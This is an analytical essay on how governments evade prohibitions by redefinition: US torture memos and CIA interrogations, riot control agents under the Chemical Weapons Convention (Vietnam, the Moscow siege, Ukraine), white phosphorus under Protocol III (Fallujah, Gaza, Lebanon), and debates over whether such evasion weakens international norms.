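The CIA's interrogations also departed from the facts on which Bybee had based his advice. The agency had told him that repetition would not be substantial, but its interrogators waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times in August 2002 and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the September 2001 attacks, 183 times in March 2003. Over twenty days, Abu Zubaydah spent 266 hours in a coffin-sized box and 29 hours in a much smaller one. Interrogators kept some prisoners awake for up to 180 hours, usually standing or in stress positions. One prisoner, Gul Rahman, died in November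 2002, probably of hypothermia, after guards left him half naked and chained on a concrete floor. None of the ten techniques in the 2002 memo involved cold. The CIA's medical staff later told its inspector general that the military's experience with the waterboard was almost irrelevant because the agency used it so differently.

In a reply released the same day, the CIA conceded that it had been unprepared to run a detention programme, had supervised it badly at first and had held some people it should not have held. It rejected the committee's findings that the techniques had been ineffective and that the agency had systematically misled the government about them. It maintained that prisoners who underwent the techniques had given useful intelligence, but said nobody could know whether other methods would have produced the same information. Defenders of the agency also complained that the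 committee's staff had worked from documents without interviewing the officers involved. The CIA largely did not dispute the committee's basic account of how often interrogators used the techniques.

### The newspapers and the word

Journalists were free to ignore the legal definition, but many stopped using the word "torture" anyway. In the Harvard student study *Torture at Times*, Desai, Pineda and colleagues (2010) searched the archives of the four largest American newspapers by circulation for waterboarding and its older names, such as the "water cure". They found 668 relevant articles and recorded whether the newspaper called the practice torture, or implied that it was, in its own voice.

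| Newspaper (news articles only) | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 44 of 54, or 81.5% (1931–1999) | 2 of 143, or 1.4% (2002–2008) |
| Los Angeles Times | 26 of 27, or 96.3% (1935–2001) | 3 of 63, or 4.8% (2006–2008) |
| Wall Street Journal | 1 of 2 (before 2005) | 1 of 63, or 1.6% (2005–2008) |
| USA Today | No coverage | 0 of 18 (2004–2008) |

When the New York Times used a softer word than "torture", it usually chose "harsh". Judging by the Ohio experiments, "harsh" may have softened readers' judgement about as much as the government's phrase, "enhanced interrogation", would have.

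The editors said they were trying to stay neutral. Desai and colleagues cite a 2009 column in which Clark Hoyt, the New York Times's public editor, suggested that journalists should not settle a live dispute by choosing a label. According to Adweek's *NYT Fires Back Over Harvard Newspaper-Waterboarding Study*, the newspaper called the study "misleading" and pointed out that its opinion pages had often carried writers who called waterboarding torture. That is true, and its own editorials did so in 11 of 20 cases between 2005 and 2008. The students thought this made matters worse because the editors apparently believed the word was accurate but kept it out of the news. They also argued that it is hardly neutral to drop an established usage just as one's own government disputes it.

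However, the study goes too far in describing a century-long consensus. American soldiers used the water cure on prisoners in the Philippines in the early 1900s, and between 1901 and 1925 the New York Times called waterboarding torture in only 10 of 84 articles. Across the whole period, it used or implied the word in 28 of 33 articles about other countries and in 16 of 208 about the United States. Excluding articles on the war on terror, the American figure is still only 15 of 75. The newspaper had long been reluctant to say that Americans tortured people, and the legal dispute gave it a respectable reason to avoid the word. It changed its policy in August 2014, when its executive editor, Dean Baquet, announced that it would use "torture" where interrogators had inflicted pain to get information. One of his reasons was that the Justice Department had decided not to prosecute, which made the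 word's legal meaning less important.

### The lawyers' defence and the ethics inquiry

The lawyers said they had been asked what the law counted as torture and had answered honestly. In the summer of 2002, the CIA told the Office of Legal Counsel that Abu Zubaydah was withholding information about planned attacks, and that intelligence "chatter" had reached the level seen before September 2001. No court had interpreted the torture statute, and no prosecutor had used it. Bybee called his advice the office's "best reading of the law". Yoo has since argued that Congress deliberately made only the most extreme acts a crime, and that a lawyer who obscures that limit out of distaste is making policy.

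This argument has some merit, because a government may lawfully go up to a legal limit, and officials in an emergency need to know where it is. But they also need to know how strong the opposing arguments are. The Office of Professional Responsibility, the Justice Department's ethics office, found that the flaws in the main memo consistently favoured a permissive view. Honest mistakes made in haste would be more likely to fall on both sides. In its final report of July 2009, the Office concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had acted in reckless disregard of his duty to give candid advice.

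David Margolis, a senior career official, overruled these conclusions in January 2010. He found that both men had shown poor judgement but had not committed misconduct, partly because the ethics office had not identified a clear enough standard of conduct. He thought Yoo's views on presidential power were extreme but sincerely held. The decision spared both men a referral to their state bars for possible discipline.

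### A list in place of a definition

Congress had already avoided arguing about the word "torture" by listing what was allowed. In 2005, it limited the Defense Department to the interrogation techniques in the Army Field Manual, but the limit did not cover prisoners in CIA custody. Congress passed a bill in 2008 to extend the limit to the CIA, but President Bush vetoed it. President Obama applied the limit to the CIA by executive order on 22 January 2009, two days after taking office. He also told interrogators not to rely on any Justice Department interpretation of interrogation law issued between 11 September 2001 and the end of the Bush administration, unless the attorney general gave further guidance.

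A later president could have revoked the order, so in November 2015 Congress wrote the rule into the annual defence act. When interrogating a prisoner held in an armed conflict, American officials may use only techniques that the manual authorises and lists. The rule exempts the FBI and other law enforcement agencies. The manual must remain public, the government must publish any change thirty days before it takes effect, and no technique may involve the use or threat of force.

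The statute that Bybee interpreted prohibited only "torture", whereas the 2015 law prohibits every technique that is not on a list. The list contains eighteen approaches, such as offering incentives or playing on a prisoner's pride, and a restricted technique called "separation". Interrogators can no longer make waterboarding lawful by renaming it, and any technique invented later is banned too unless it is added to the list. There is still room to dispute what the listed techniques allow. The manual guarantees a separated prisoner only four hours of continuous sleep in every twenty-four, and in 2014 the UN Committee against Torture objected that this amounted to authorising sleep deprivation.

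## How did the disputes over riot control agents and white phosphorus turn on definitions?

A police officer may lawfully fire tear gas at rioters, but a soldier who drops the same gas into an enemy trench breaks the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that wants to use tear gas can therefore accept every definition in the treaty and argue about whether the setting counts as warfare, whereas the Bush administration's lawyers had to narrow the definition of "torture" to exclude what interrogators did. White phosphorus, a waxy solid that catches fire in air and gives off dense white smoke, raises a similar problem under a different treaty, whose rules depend on what the maker designed a shell to do.

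### What the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and now has 193 members. The text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. That covers chlorine, pesticides and many medicines. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the Convention permits and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose.

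Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The Convention permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity "as a method of warfare"
- "law enforcement including domestic riot control"

The Convention also lists chemicals in schedules, but mainly to tell inspectors what to monitor. A newly invented poison is subject to the ban even if it isn't listed. The condition about types and quantities means that outsiders don't have to rely only on a government's word. For example, a waterworks needs chlorine in tanks but has no use for it in artillery shells.

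Riot control agents are defined separately, as unscheduled chemicals that quickly irritate the senses or disable people, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. CS, a common tear gas, is one. Article I forbids states to use them "as a method of warfare", but the clause on law enforcement lets police use them.

American officials at first read the separate definition as an exemption. In April 1994 the American negotiator Stephen Ledogar told the Senate that riot control agents "themselves are not considered chemical weapons", although the Convention prohibited their use in warfare. Two Harvard professors and a law graduate, Chayes, Meselson and Smith, disagreed that June in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*. They argued that anything that irritates or disables people incapacitates them temporarily, so every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical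 and the general purpose criterion applies to it. Their example was a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with tear gas. Ledogar's reading would let a state make and keep the shells as long as it never fired them in war, whereas under their reading the shells are chemical weapons from the start, because police have no need for howitzers.

The reading by Chayes and colleagues fits the text better. Ledogar's side could ask why the drafters added a special ban on using tear gas in warfare if the general rule already covered it. Chayes and colleagues answered that the drafters repeated themselves deliberately, because the United States had long claimed that an earlier treaty did not apply to tear gas.

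But the Convention never defines "law enforcement" or "method of warfare". Chayes and colleagues asked whether a government fighting a civil war could gas the rebels and say it was enforcing its criminal law. They thought allowing this would defeat the whole treaty, and proposed a guideline that nothing counts as law enforcement if it would otherwise be a method of warfare. The guideline is sensible, but the negotiators did not write it into the text.

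Even the police can lose the exemption. *From irritant to tear-gas* (2020), a set of Arms Control Law blog posts on the history and law of tear gas, cites a legal commentary arguing that a riot control agent legally becomes a chemical weapon when people cannot leave the gas in time and its effects no longer wear off by themselves. People may be unable to leave because they are infirm or because the police have fired the gas inside a building. The commentary also counts rocket launchers and cluster bombs that spread tear gas over a large area as chemical weapons, because policing does not require them.

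### CS gas in Vietnam

The earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". People disagreed about whether "other" meant every other gas or only gases that resemble the poisonous ones. The French text has a word closer to "similar". Britain said in 1930 that the Protocol covered tear gas. The United States, which did not ratify the Protocol until 1975, held that it did not cover tear gas.

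American forces used CS widely in Vietnam. According to Arms Control Law, they used it to fight in tunnels and to separate civilians from irregular fighters who had entered towns and villages. When reporters revealed the use of gas in March 1965, Secretary of State Dean Rusk denied that the country was embarking on gas warfare and compared the agents to those that police use.

Government papers of the time sorted chemicals in the same way. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) names the countries that had used lethal chemical agents: both sides in the First World War, Italy in Abyssinia, Japan in China, and the United Arab Republic in Yemen. It separately records that the United States and its allies had used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. President Nixon soon afterwards renounced the first use of both lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons. According to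 the *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), this promise did not cover riot control agents. CS incapacitates people, if only briefly, so the policy depended on treating "riot control" and "incapacitating" agents as different kinds of chemical. The term "riot control agent" describes a setting, but the army kept the name when it used the gas in tunnels, where there were no riots.

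Arms Control Law points out that American soldiers and diplomats had argued since the 1920s that non-lethal gases were different, so Washington did not invent this view to excuse the war. Most other governments disagreed. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions, that the Protocol covered all chemical agents of warfare, whatever their effects. Britain, which had begun using CS in Northern Ireland that summer, changed its position two months later. It still held that the Protocol covered the tear gases of 1930, but said CS was so much less harmful that it fell outside it.

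### "Defensive military modes to save lives"

In April 1975, President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of tear gas in war "except in defensive military modes to save lives". *Executive Order 11850* (Ford, 1975) gave four examples of this exception and required the president's approval in advance. The order sets national policy and does not address what international law requires. Chayes and colleagues later tested each example against the Chemical Weapons Convention.

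| Use in Ford's order | Would the Convention allow it? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling riots in areas under American military control, including riots by prisoners of war | Generally yes | Prisoners are not combatants, and stopping a riot barely advances the war |
| Responding when an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack | No | Stripping enemy fighters of their cover is a military objective |
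| Rescuing downed aircrew, passengers and escaping prisoners in remote areas | Sometimes | Whose territory it is, and whether the gas is aimed at enemy combatants |
| Protecting convoys behind the front from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitaries | Sometimes | Whether the attackers are fighting in a war |

In the convoy example, whether using the gas is lawful depends on how the attackers are described, even if the soldiers, the lorries and the gas are the same. If the people attacking the lorries are combatants in a war, using the gas is unlawful, but if they are criminals, it may be lawful.

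The second example is the best argument for allowing tear gas in battle. If gunmen are firing from behind a crowd, tear gas may spare people whom bullets would kill. In 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained that the law often let American troops shoot someone but not use a non-lethal agent on them. Chayes and colleagues would forbid any use on enemy combatants, whatever the purpose. They admitted that a truly harmless purpose was conceivable, but thought such cases extremely rare and feared that an exception would invite self-serving claims. They also doubted the humanitarian benefit, because civilians blinded by gas have trouble getting out of the line of fire.

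Experience in Vietnam supports their suspicion. In early 1966, newspapers reported that American helicopters had dropped CS on an area held by the Viet Cong shortly before B-52s bombed it. Tear gas doesn't save lives when it drives people out of their shelters just before bombs fall. Whether using it is merciful depends on what the army does next, which a rule about the gas alone cannot control.

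When the Senate approved the Convention in April 1997, it told the president to leave Ford's order intact. It also claimed a right to use riot control agents, even against combatants, in some peacekeeping operations and in conflicts to which the United States was not a party. That August, American helicopters in NATO's peacekeeping force dropped tear gas on a crowd in the Bosnian town of Brčko while troops evacuated international police officers. Arms Control Law reports another American case that September and no known case after it, and concludes that in practice the country has joined the international consensus.

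### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002, about forty Chechen militants with guns and explosives took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and demanded that Russian forces leave Chechnya. On the third night, Russian security forces pumped an aerosol into the hall, waited for it to take effect and stormed the building. They killed all the militants. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the aerosol and the poor medical care that followed.

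Russia's health minister said the aerosol contained derivatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and that such substances could not in themselves be called lethal. The government did not give the aerosol's exact composition. A decade later, British defence scientists who had tested survivors' clothing and urine reported finding two drugs from the fentanyl family, carfentanil and remifentanil.

These drugs are not on the Convention's schedules, and they aren't riot control agents, because they act on the brain and make people unconscious instead of irritating their eyes and throats. Russia could still say that freeing hostages in its own capital was law enforcement. The Convention's phrase is "law enforcement *including* domestic riot control", which suggests that the police may use toxic chemicals for something other than riots, and perhaps chemicals other than tear gas.

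Chayes and colleagues had warned of this eight years earlier. They held that riot control agents were the only toxic chemicals of a "type" suited to law enforcement, except for those used to carry out a court's sentence, as in lethal injection. They also noticed that states must declare the chemicals they hold for riot control, but not those they keep for other kinds of law enforcement. Several countries were already developing new disabling chemicals, and other governments would have had no way to check what they were for.

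Such chemicals have gone by many names, including "calmatives", "immobilising agents", "knock-out gas" and "advanced riot control agents". The last name is the most useful to anyone who wants to keep them, because it puts sedatives that can stop a person's breathing in the same category as tear gas.

The Russian government could reasonably say it had no good options. The militants had wired the hall with explosives, and a conventional assault might have killed nearly everyone. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas but ruled that Russia had violated the right to life by planning and carrying out the rescue badly. The court applied human rights law and did not settle what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

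A hostage rescue is recognisably police work, but the militants had come from a war. The Arms Control Association's *Perilous Paths* notes a concern that the lines between law enforcement, counterinsurgency and low-level conflict may blur. A government that equips its police with sedative aerosols also acquires the equipment and training to use them in battle.

### The decision of 2021

The treaty's members took nineteen years to answer the question raised by the Moscow theatre siege. On 1 December 2021 they adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which holds that using such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. It had 52 co-sponsors, according to the OPCW (2021), and passed by 85 votes to 10. The United States led the effort, partly because it believed Russia and Iran were developing these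 chemicals for offensive use, according to its *Condition 10(C) Report*.

The members start from the condition about types and quantities. The treaty's scientific advisers had found that these chemicals could have a very low safety margin as an aerosol. An aerosol spreads unevenly, people differ in their response, and the user needs it to work fast. In a theatre, a dose high enough to knock out a gunman before he can detonate a bomb may kill a hostage sitting closer to the vent. If no one can deliver the chemical safely, its type doesn't suit the purpose, even if the purpose is genuine.

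Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told the state news agency TASS that it contradicted the Convention and did not specify which chemicals it banned. He estimated that there were about 10,000 of them, with uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. His objection overlooks that the decision prohibits one way of using the chemicals on people and leaves every other permitted purpose alone, so hospitals can still give patients fentanyl.

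In 2020 Russia had made a more substantial proposal. Its paper, quoted in Dando (2020), called for an extensive study, agreed meanings for "law enforcement purposes" and "temporary disabling effect", and amendments to the Convention, including its definitions. Clearer terms would have helped, since vague ones had caused the dispute. But a single member can block an amendment by voting against it, so the proposal could also have postponed any restriction indefinitely. The majority instead interpreted the existing words, which needed only a vote.

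The decision covers only aerosols, so it doesn't settle the status of a drugged dart. It is also an "understanding" of the treaty and leaves the text unchanged. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* observes that the ten countries that voted against it may not feel bound by it.

### Tear gas in the trenches of Ukraine

Since 2022, Ukraine has accused Russia of using tear gas to force Ukrainian soldiers out of cover. Drones drop gas grenades into trenches and dugouts, and the men who climb out become easy targets for other drones or artillery, according to The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*. If that is accurate, Russia is plainly using tear gas as a method of warfare. In May 2023 a Russian battalion commander, Vladislav Vodolazsky, claimed to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian troops, according to University of Navarra's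 *The use of Riot Control Agents*.

The OPCW was cautious at first. In May 2024 it considered the accusations that each side had made against the other "insufficiently substantiated". Ukraine then asked for technical help, and the organisation's inspectors produced three reports:

- In November 2024 the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories, working separately, had found CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench that Ukraine said Russian forces had attacked on 20 September.
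- In February 2025 the OPCW (2025) reported CS or related compounds in grenades, soil and vegetation from three incidents in October 2024.
- In June 2025, OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) described an incident near the village of Mariivka that February. A border guard had intercepted the video feed from an approaching drone, and his commander shot at it when it was about thirty metres away. The guards found two grenades beside the burning wreck. Both contained CS or chemicals related to it.

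None of these reports established who had used the gas. The inspectors checked the seals on the samples, the dates and locations recorded in the digital files, and the witnesses' accounts. They wrote that the posts stood along the "confrontation lines with the opposing troops", which places the gas on a battlefield but does not identify who used it. Some of the press went further, and Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* credited the organisation with a finding about Russia that was not in its report.

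In November 2026, Ukrainian investigators, with OPCW assistance, published a report on the attack of 20 September 2024 that for the first time connected the gas to the Russian military, according to Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*. They relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they said showed a drone dropping the grenade. They also traced the munition from a Russian state-owned factory through a military arsenal to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 such attacks and, according to Quell, that soldiers needed medical care in 3,000 of them.

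On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop, The Straits Times reports in *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. They also wanted the OPCW to identify the perpetrators through its own mechanisms, as did Britain in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. An independent finding would carry more weight, because Ukraine is a party to the war and the OPCW's approval of Ukraine's methods doesn't mean it agrees with Ukraine's conclusions.

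Russia could have made the definitional argument that it was enforcing Russian law in the several Ukrainian regions it claims to have annexed, much as Chayes and colleagues feared a government might do in a civil war. Its representatives have instead disputed the facts, which is literal denial in Cohen's terms. The envoy Vladimir Tarabrin called the accusations groundless and said that Ukraine was the one using riot control chemicals and chloropicrin, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports his claim that the Telegram post was a fabrication.

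In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent that armies first used in the First World War. Its use would leave even less room for argument, because the Convention's definition of riot control agents excludes the chemicals listed in its schedules, and chloropicrin is one of them.

### White phosphorus and Protocol III

Soldiers use white phosphorus because it burns on contact with air and produces a thick smoke that hides troops. It also sticks to skin, burns deep into flesh, and can reignite when a doctor removes the dressing. The Chemical Weapons Convention concerns harm done by toxicity, and an army that uses white phosphorus for smoke or heat is not relying on its toxic properties, although people often, and understandably, call it a chemical weapon. The American policy paper of 1969 likewise put smoke, flame and incendiary agents outside both chemical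 and biological warfare.

The general purpose criterion still applies to anyone who relies on white phosphorus's toxicity. In 2005 an OPCW spokesman, Peter Kaiser, said that white phosphorus was lawful as a smokescreen, but that using its toxic or caustic properties as a weapon would be prohibited. Whether a shell counts as a chemical weapon therefore depends on the purpose for which it is used. That purpose would be difficult to prove, because the smoke irritates the lungs whatever the intent.

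Fire has its own treaty. Protocol III of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980 largely in response to the use of napalm in Vietnam, defines an incendiary weapon as one "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. It then excludes munitions that may have "incidental incendiary effects, such as illuminants, tracers, smoke or signalling systems". For weapons inside the definition, there are three main rules:

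- Nobody may attack civilians or civilian objects with them.
- Nobody may drop them from aircraft on a military target within a concentration of civilians.
- Ground forces may fire them at such a target only if it is clearly separated from the civilians and they take all feasible precautions.

The Protocol does not forbid burning enemy soldiers.

A white phosphorus shell designed to make smoke falls outside Protocol III, however an army uses it. A gunner who fires one at a house to burn it down has not used an incendiary weapon as the treaty defines it, although he may have committed a war crime under the general rule against attacking civilians.

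The exclusion has a legitimate purpose. Armies need to hide their troops, light up the ground at night and mark positions, and few countries would have joined a treaty that treated every flare as an incendiary weapon. A smokescreen can also save lives, including civilian ones, if it lets soldiers withdraw without a gun battle.

### Fallujah

In November 2004, American and Iraqi government troops fought their way into the city of Fallujah, which insurgents controlled. Reports soon followed that the Americans had used forbidden weapons. The State Department replied on its website that phosphorus shells were legal and that American forces had used them very sparingly, firing them into the air to light up enemy positions at night, not at enemy fighters.

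This was untrue. In the spring of 2005 three American soldiers described the battle in the army's own magazine, *Field Artillery*. Their unit had used white phosphorus for smokescreens and also fired it at insurgents in trenches and holes that ordinary explosive shells could not reach. The phosphorus drove the men out and high explosive killed them. The gunners called these "shake and bake" missions.

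Few people outside the army noticed the article until that November, when the Italian broadcaster RAI showed a documentary alleging that white phosphorus had killed civilians in Fallujah. The State Department then corrected its website. A Pentagon spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Barry Venable, told the BBC that American forces had used white phosphorus as an incendiary weapon against enemy combatants, and denied that it was a chemical weapon. The film's claims about civilian deaths remained disputed.

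The first official account was factually false. The second was an argument about categories, and it was legally stronger because Protocol III would not have protected the insurgents even if it had covered the shells, and the United States had not yet joined it. The United States ratified the Protocol in 2009 but reserved the right to use incendiary weapons against targets among civilians where it judged that they would do less harm than the alternatives.

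Critics found a precedent for calling phosphorus a chemical weapon in a 1991 American intelligence report, which relayed a claim that Iraq might have used "phosphorous chemical weapons" against the Kurds. The claim was raw information from a Kurdish source and the report did not state a legal position, so it proves little about the law. It does suggest that the label "chemical" was used more readily when the accused was Saddam Hussein.

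The tactic in Fallujah closely resembles the one Ukraine attributes to Russia. In both, soldiers use a substance to drive men out of cover and then kill them with something else. Tear gas is unlawful in this role because it works by irritating the body. White phosphorus is far more dangerous, but an army may use it to burn enemy fighters out of a trench as long as it relies on the fire and not on the poison. This difference will seem absurd to anyone who thinks the two treaties rank weapons by cruelty, but its defenders can answer that the taboo on poison gas exists to keep all gas off the battlefield, because soldiers under attack cannot tell a mild gas from a deadly one and may retaliate with something worse.

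### Gaza and Lebanon

Israel's official account also changed during its offensive in Gaza between December 2008 and January 2009. On 13 January its chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, said that the army did not use white phosphorus, although photographs had already shown its distinctive bursts over Gaza. Israel later acknowledged using it. In a legal report in July 2009, it maintained that the shells were smoke munitions fired to hide its tanks from anti-tank crews, and that Protocol III, which Israel had not joined, did not cover them.

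The shells were mostly an American type that bursts in the air and scatters 116 burning wedges of felt over an area up to 250 metres across. On 15 January some hit the main compound of the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in Gaza City, where about 700 people were sheltering, and burned down a warehouse full of aid. Two days later others hit a UN school in Beit Lahia, where two young brothers died.

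Human Rights Watch did not dispute that smokescreens are lawful. It argued that in several places there were no Israeli troops nearby to hide, and that Israel's own arms industry made a phosphorus-free smoke shell that would have worked. These facts cast doubt on the claimed purpose, but that purpose hardly matters under Protocol III, which classifies a shell by its design. Human Rights Watch therefore relied on the general laws of war, which forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. A UN inquiry led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone also relied on those laws. It accepted that international law did not ban white phosphorus, but found that Israel had been systematically reckless in using it in built-up areas.

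In 2013 the Israeli army told the country's Supreme Court that it would stop using white phosphorus in populated areas, with two narrow exceptions disclosed only to the judges. The restriction applied to a substance and a place, so it was much harder to evade by calling a shell a smoke munition. But because the exceptions were secret, outsiders could not tell whether a particular use violated it.

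The dispute returned in October 2023. Human Rights Watch said it had verified videos of white phosphorus bursting over Gaza City's port and over two rural places on the Israeli-Lebanese border. Israel's army called the accusation about Gaza unequivocally false. It said of Lebanon that its main smoke shells contained no white phosphorus, but that some others did, and that it used these lawfully to create smokescreens and not to start fires.

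By June 2024 Human Rights Watch had verified the use of white phosphorus in at least 17 municipalities in southern Lebanon, including five where shells burst over populated residential areas. Lebanon's health ministry had counted 173 people injured by white phosphorus. Amnesty International investigated an attack on the border village of Dhayra on 16 October 2023, found it indiscriminate and called for a war crimes investigation. Lebanon's membership in Protocol III does not bind Israel, and even if it did, the Protocol's definition of incendiary weapons would probably exclude the shells.

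### The setting and the design

A government can try to escape the rule when it fires tear gas by describing a battle as a riot or a police operation. Other people can check that description against what they see. A trench on a front line is clearly part of a battlefield, which may be why Russia has disputed the evidence but not whether the setting was a battlefield. Places such as an occupied town or a besieged theatre are harder to classify, because soldiers and police do similar work there and either description may be partly true.

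The classification of a white phosphorus shell depends on a much earlier decision, made in a factory or procurement office years before the shell is used, that it was for making smoke. Nothing a soldier later does with the shell can change its category. An investigator may find the burned houses, the felt wedges and the casualties without learning anything about what the maker "primarily designed" the shell to do. The manufacturer and the army that ordered the shells are best placed to know, and both have an interest in saying that they wanted smoke.

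## Did renaming weaken these taboos or show that they held?

American officials who approved waterboarding said the United States did not torture, and those who defended the use of tear gas in Vietnam said the country was not waging gas warfare. Scholars of international norms disagree about how such claims affect a taboo. Some think the claims acknowledge the rule's authority, because nobody explains away a breach of a rule that has none. Others think a government can keep acknowledging the rule in this way for years while redefining it until it forbids little or nothing.

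### Excuses as a sign of respect

The best-known argument that evasion can show a rule still holds comes from the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1986 on American support for armed rebels in Nicaragua. States had used force so often since 1945 that there was room to doubt whether the ban on it was still law. The judges reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within that rule, even if the defence is a bad one.

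In a related argument, the political scientist Richard Price wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that people who lie or quibble about using poison gas still expect others to condemn them. In 1899 several powers promised not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it, so German officials could say that nobody had fired a projectile. Italy excused its use of gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s as a reprisal. Iraq denied for years that it was gassing Iranian troops, and then said that Iran had done it first.

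The quibble about cylinders also failed in the long run, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 covers gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", however an army delivers them. But an excuse shows only that the speaker expects others to object. Iraq may have acknowledged the taboo by denying that it used gas, but its army kept using gas.

Birdsall (2016), in *But we don’t call it ‘torture’!*, defends a similar view of the torture norm. She points out that the Bush administration's lawyers cited the Convention against Torture throughout and that the president himself called torture wrong, so they disputed what the norm covered and left its validity alone. She then lists the people who refused to accept their reading:

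- The Senate voted 90 to 9 for Senator John McCain's bill on the treatment of prisoners.
- Philip Zelikow, an adviser to the secretary of state, wrote a dissenting memo in February 2006. The White House tried to collect and destroy every copy.
- Louise Arbour, the UN's human rights chief, said in 2005 that an illegal technique "remains illegal whatever new description a government might wish to give it".
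- In 2007 the appeal judges of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that the organ-failure test would not change customary law even if the American executive had adopted it, however powerful the country was.

Birdsall adds that by 2007 the administration was arguing less that its methods were not torture and more that they had been necessary. In Cohen's terms, it had moved from interpretive to implicatory denial. This supports her case, because officials would have had less need of a second defence if their new name for the methods had been accepted. She concludes that the dispute clarified the prohibition and arguably strengthened it.

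Nearly all of this evidence consists of statements by judges, legislators and officials. Birdsall also claims that the administration's reading had very little public support, which is hard to reconcile with polls that found majority support for torture in 2009 and for the CIA's methods in 2014.

### A norm that goes backwards

Birdsall was arguing against the political scientist Ryder McKeown. In a standard account by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, a norm emerges, spreads from state to state and becomes so widely internalised that people take it for granted. McKeown added a further stage, "norm regress", as Duck of Minerva's *Death to Norms* (2012) explains, and used American policy on torture as his example. In *Norm regress*, he describes key members of the Bush administration as "norm revisionists" and asks how the most important proponent of the norm against torture came to weaken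 it. In his subtitle he predicts the norm's "slow death", which a country can cause without repealing any law.

The best evidence for this view comes from within the United States, where the public became more favourable to torture after 2001 and films and television portrayed it more favourably. The philosopher Christopher Kutz went further than McKeown and judged the American norm probably dead, largely because of the opinion polls, according to a reply to him in Ethics & International Affairs' *How Norms Die* (2014). Kutz argued that earlier governments had tortured surreptitiously, and that policymakers had generally regarded torture as ruled out, not as one option to weigh against others.

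Kutz is describing a taboo in the strict sense, and on that point he and McKeown have the stronger case. Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016 after publicly promising, without a euphemism, to bring back "a hell of a lot worse than waterboarding", though his first administration had not acted on the promise by the time Schmidt and Sikkink described it in 2019, partly because military leaders resisted.

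Birdsall and McKeown can therefore both be largely right. Under Buzas's distinction between a law and the norm behind it, a prohibition can become clearer as law while weakening as a taboo. Even Congress's list of permitted techniques fits this description, since Congress needed it only because the word "torture" had protected prisoners so little.

Dixon (2017), in *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms*, studied six decades of Turkey's official account of the Armenian Genocide. She calls Turkey's method "rhetorical adaptation", in which a state uses the content of a norm to resist pressure to comply or to make a violation look smaller. She divides it into norm disregard, norm avoidance, norm interpretation and norm signalling. Norm interpretation is closest to definitional evasion. Turkish officials have argued, for example, that the deaths of 1915 do not meet the legal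 definition of genocide, which requires intent to destroy a group, because there was no such intent.

Turkey changed its arguments repeatedly over those decades, which suggests that the norm against genocide put pressure on its officials, but they never accepted the charge. So a government can spend sixty years making excuses that confirm a norm's authority without coming any closer to complying with it.

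Rhetorical adaptation can also change the norm itself. *Rhetorical adaptation, normative resistance and international order-making* examines China's part in shaping the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. China participated from the first discussions of the principle to the 2011 intervention in Libya, and worked traditional ideas of sovereignty into it while avoiding much of the blame for obstructing it. The American lawyers, by contrast, wrote their definition in secret, and it was almost universally criticized once it leaked.

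### Did other states start to torture?

If redefinition erodes a norm, we would expect other governments to imitate it. Schmidt and Sikkink looked for signs of this in treaties, diplomatic cables, torture statistics and enforcement in *Breaking the Ban?* (2019). They reject Birdsall's view that the US government disputed only the content of the torture norm. They argue that the norm allows no exceptions, so lawyers who argued for one were attacking the norm itself. The attack was covert because the government still said in public that it did not torture.

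No state withdrew from the Convention against Torture, and more than forty joined after 2000, for a total of 162 by 2017. Ten of the newcomers opted out of recognising its monitoring committee's powers, and four refused its definition of torture where it conflicted with their own law, as the United States had done earlier. But while few states had formally objected to such reservations before 2000, 26 did so afterwards. The number of states with a standing invitation to UN human rights experts also rose, from 2 in 1999 to 117 in 2017.

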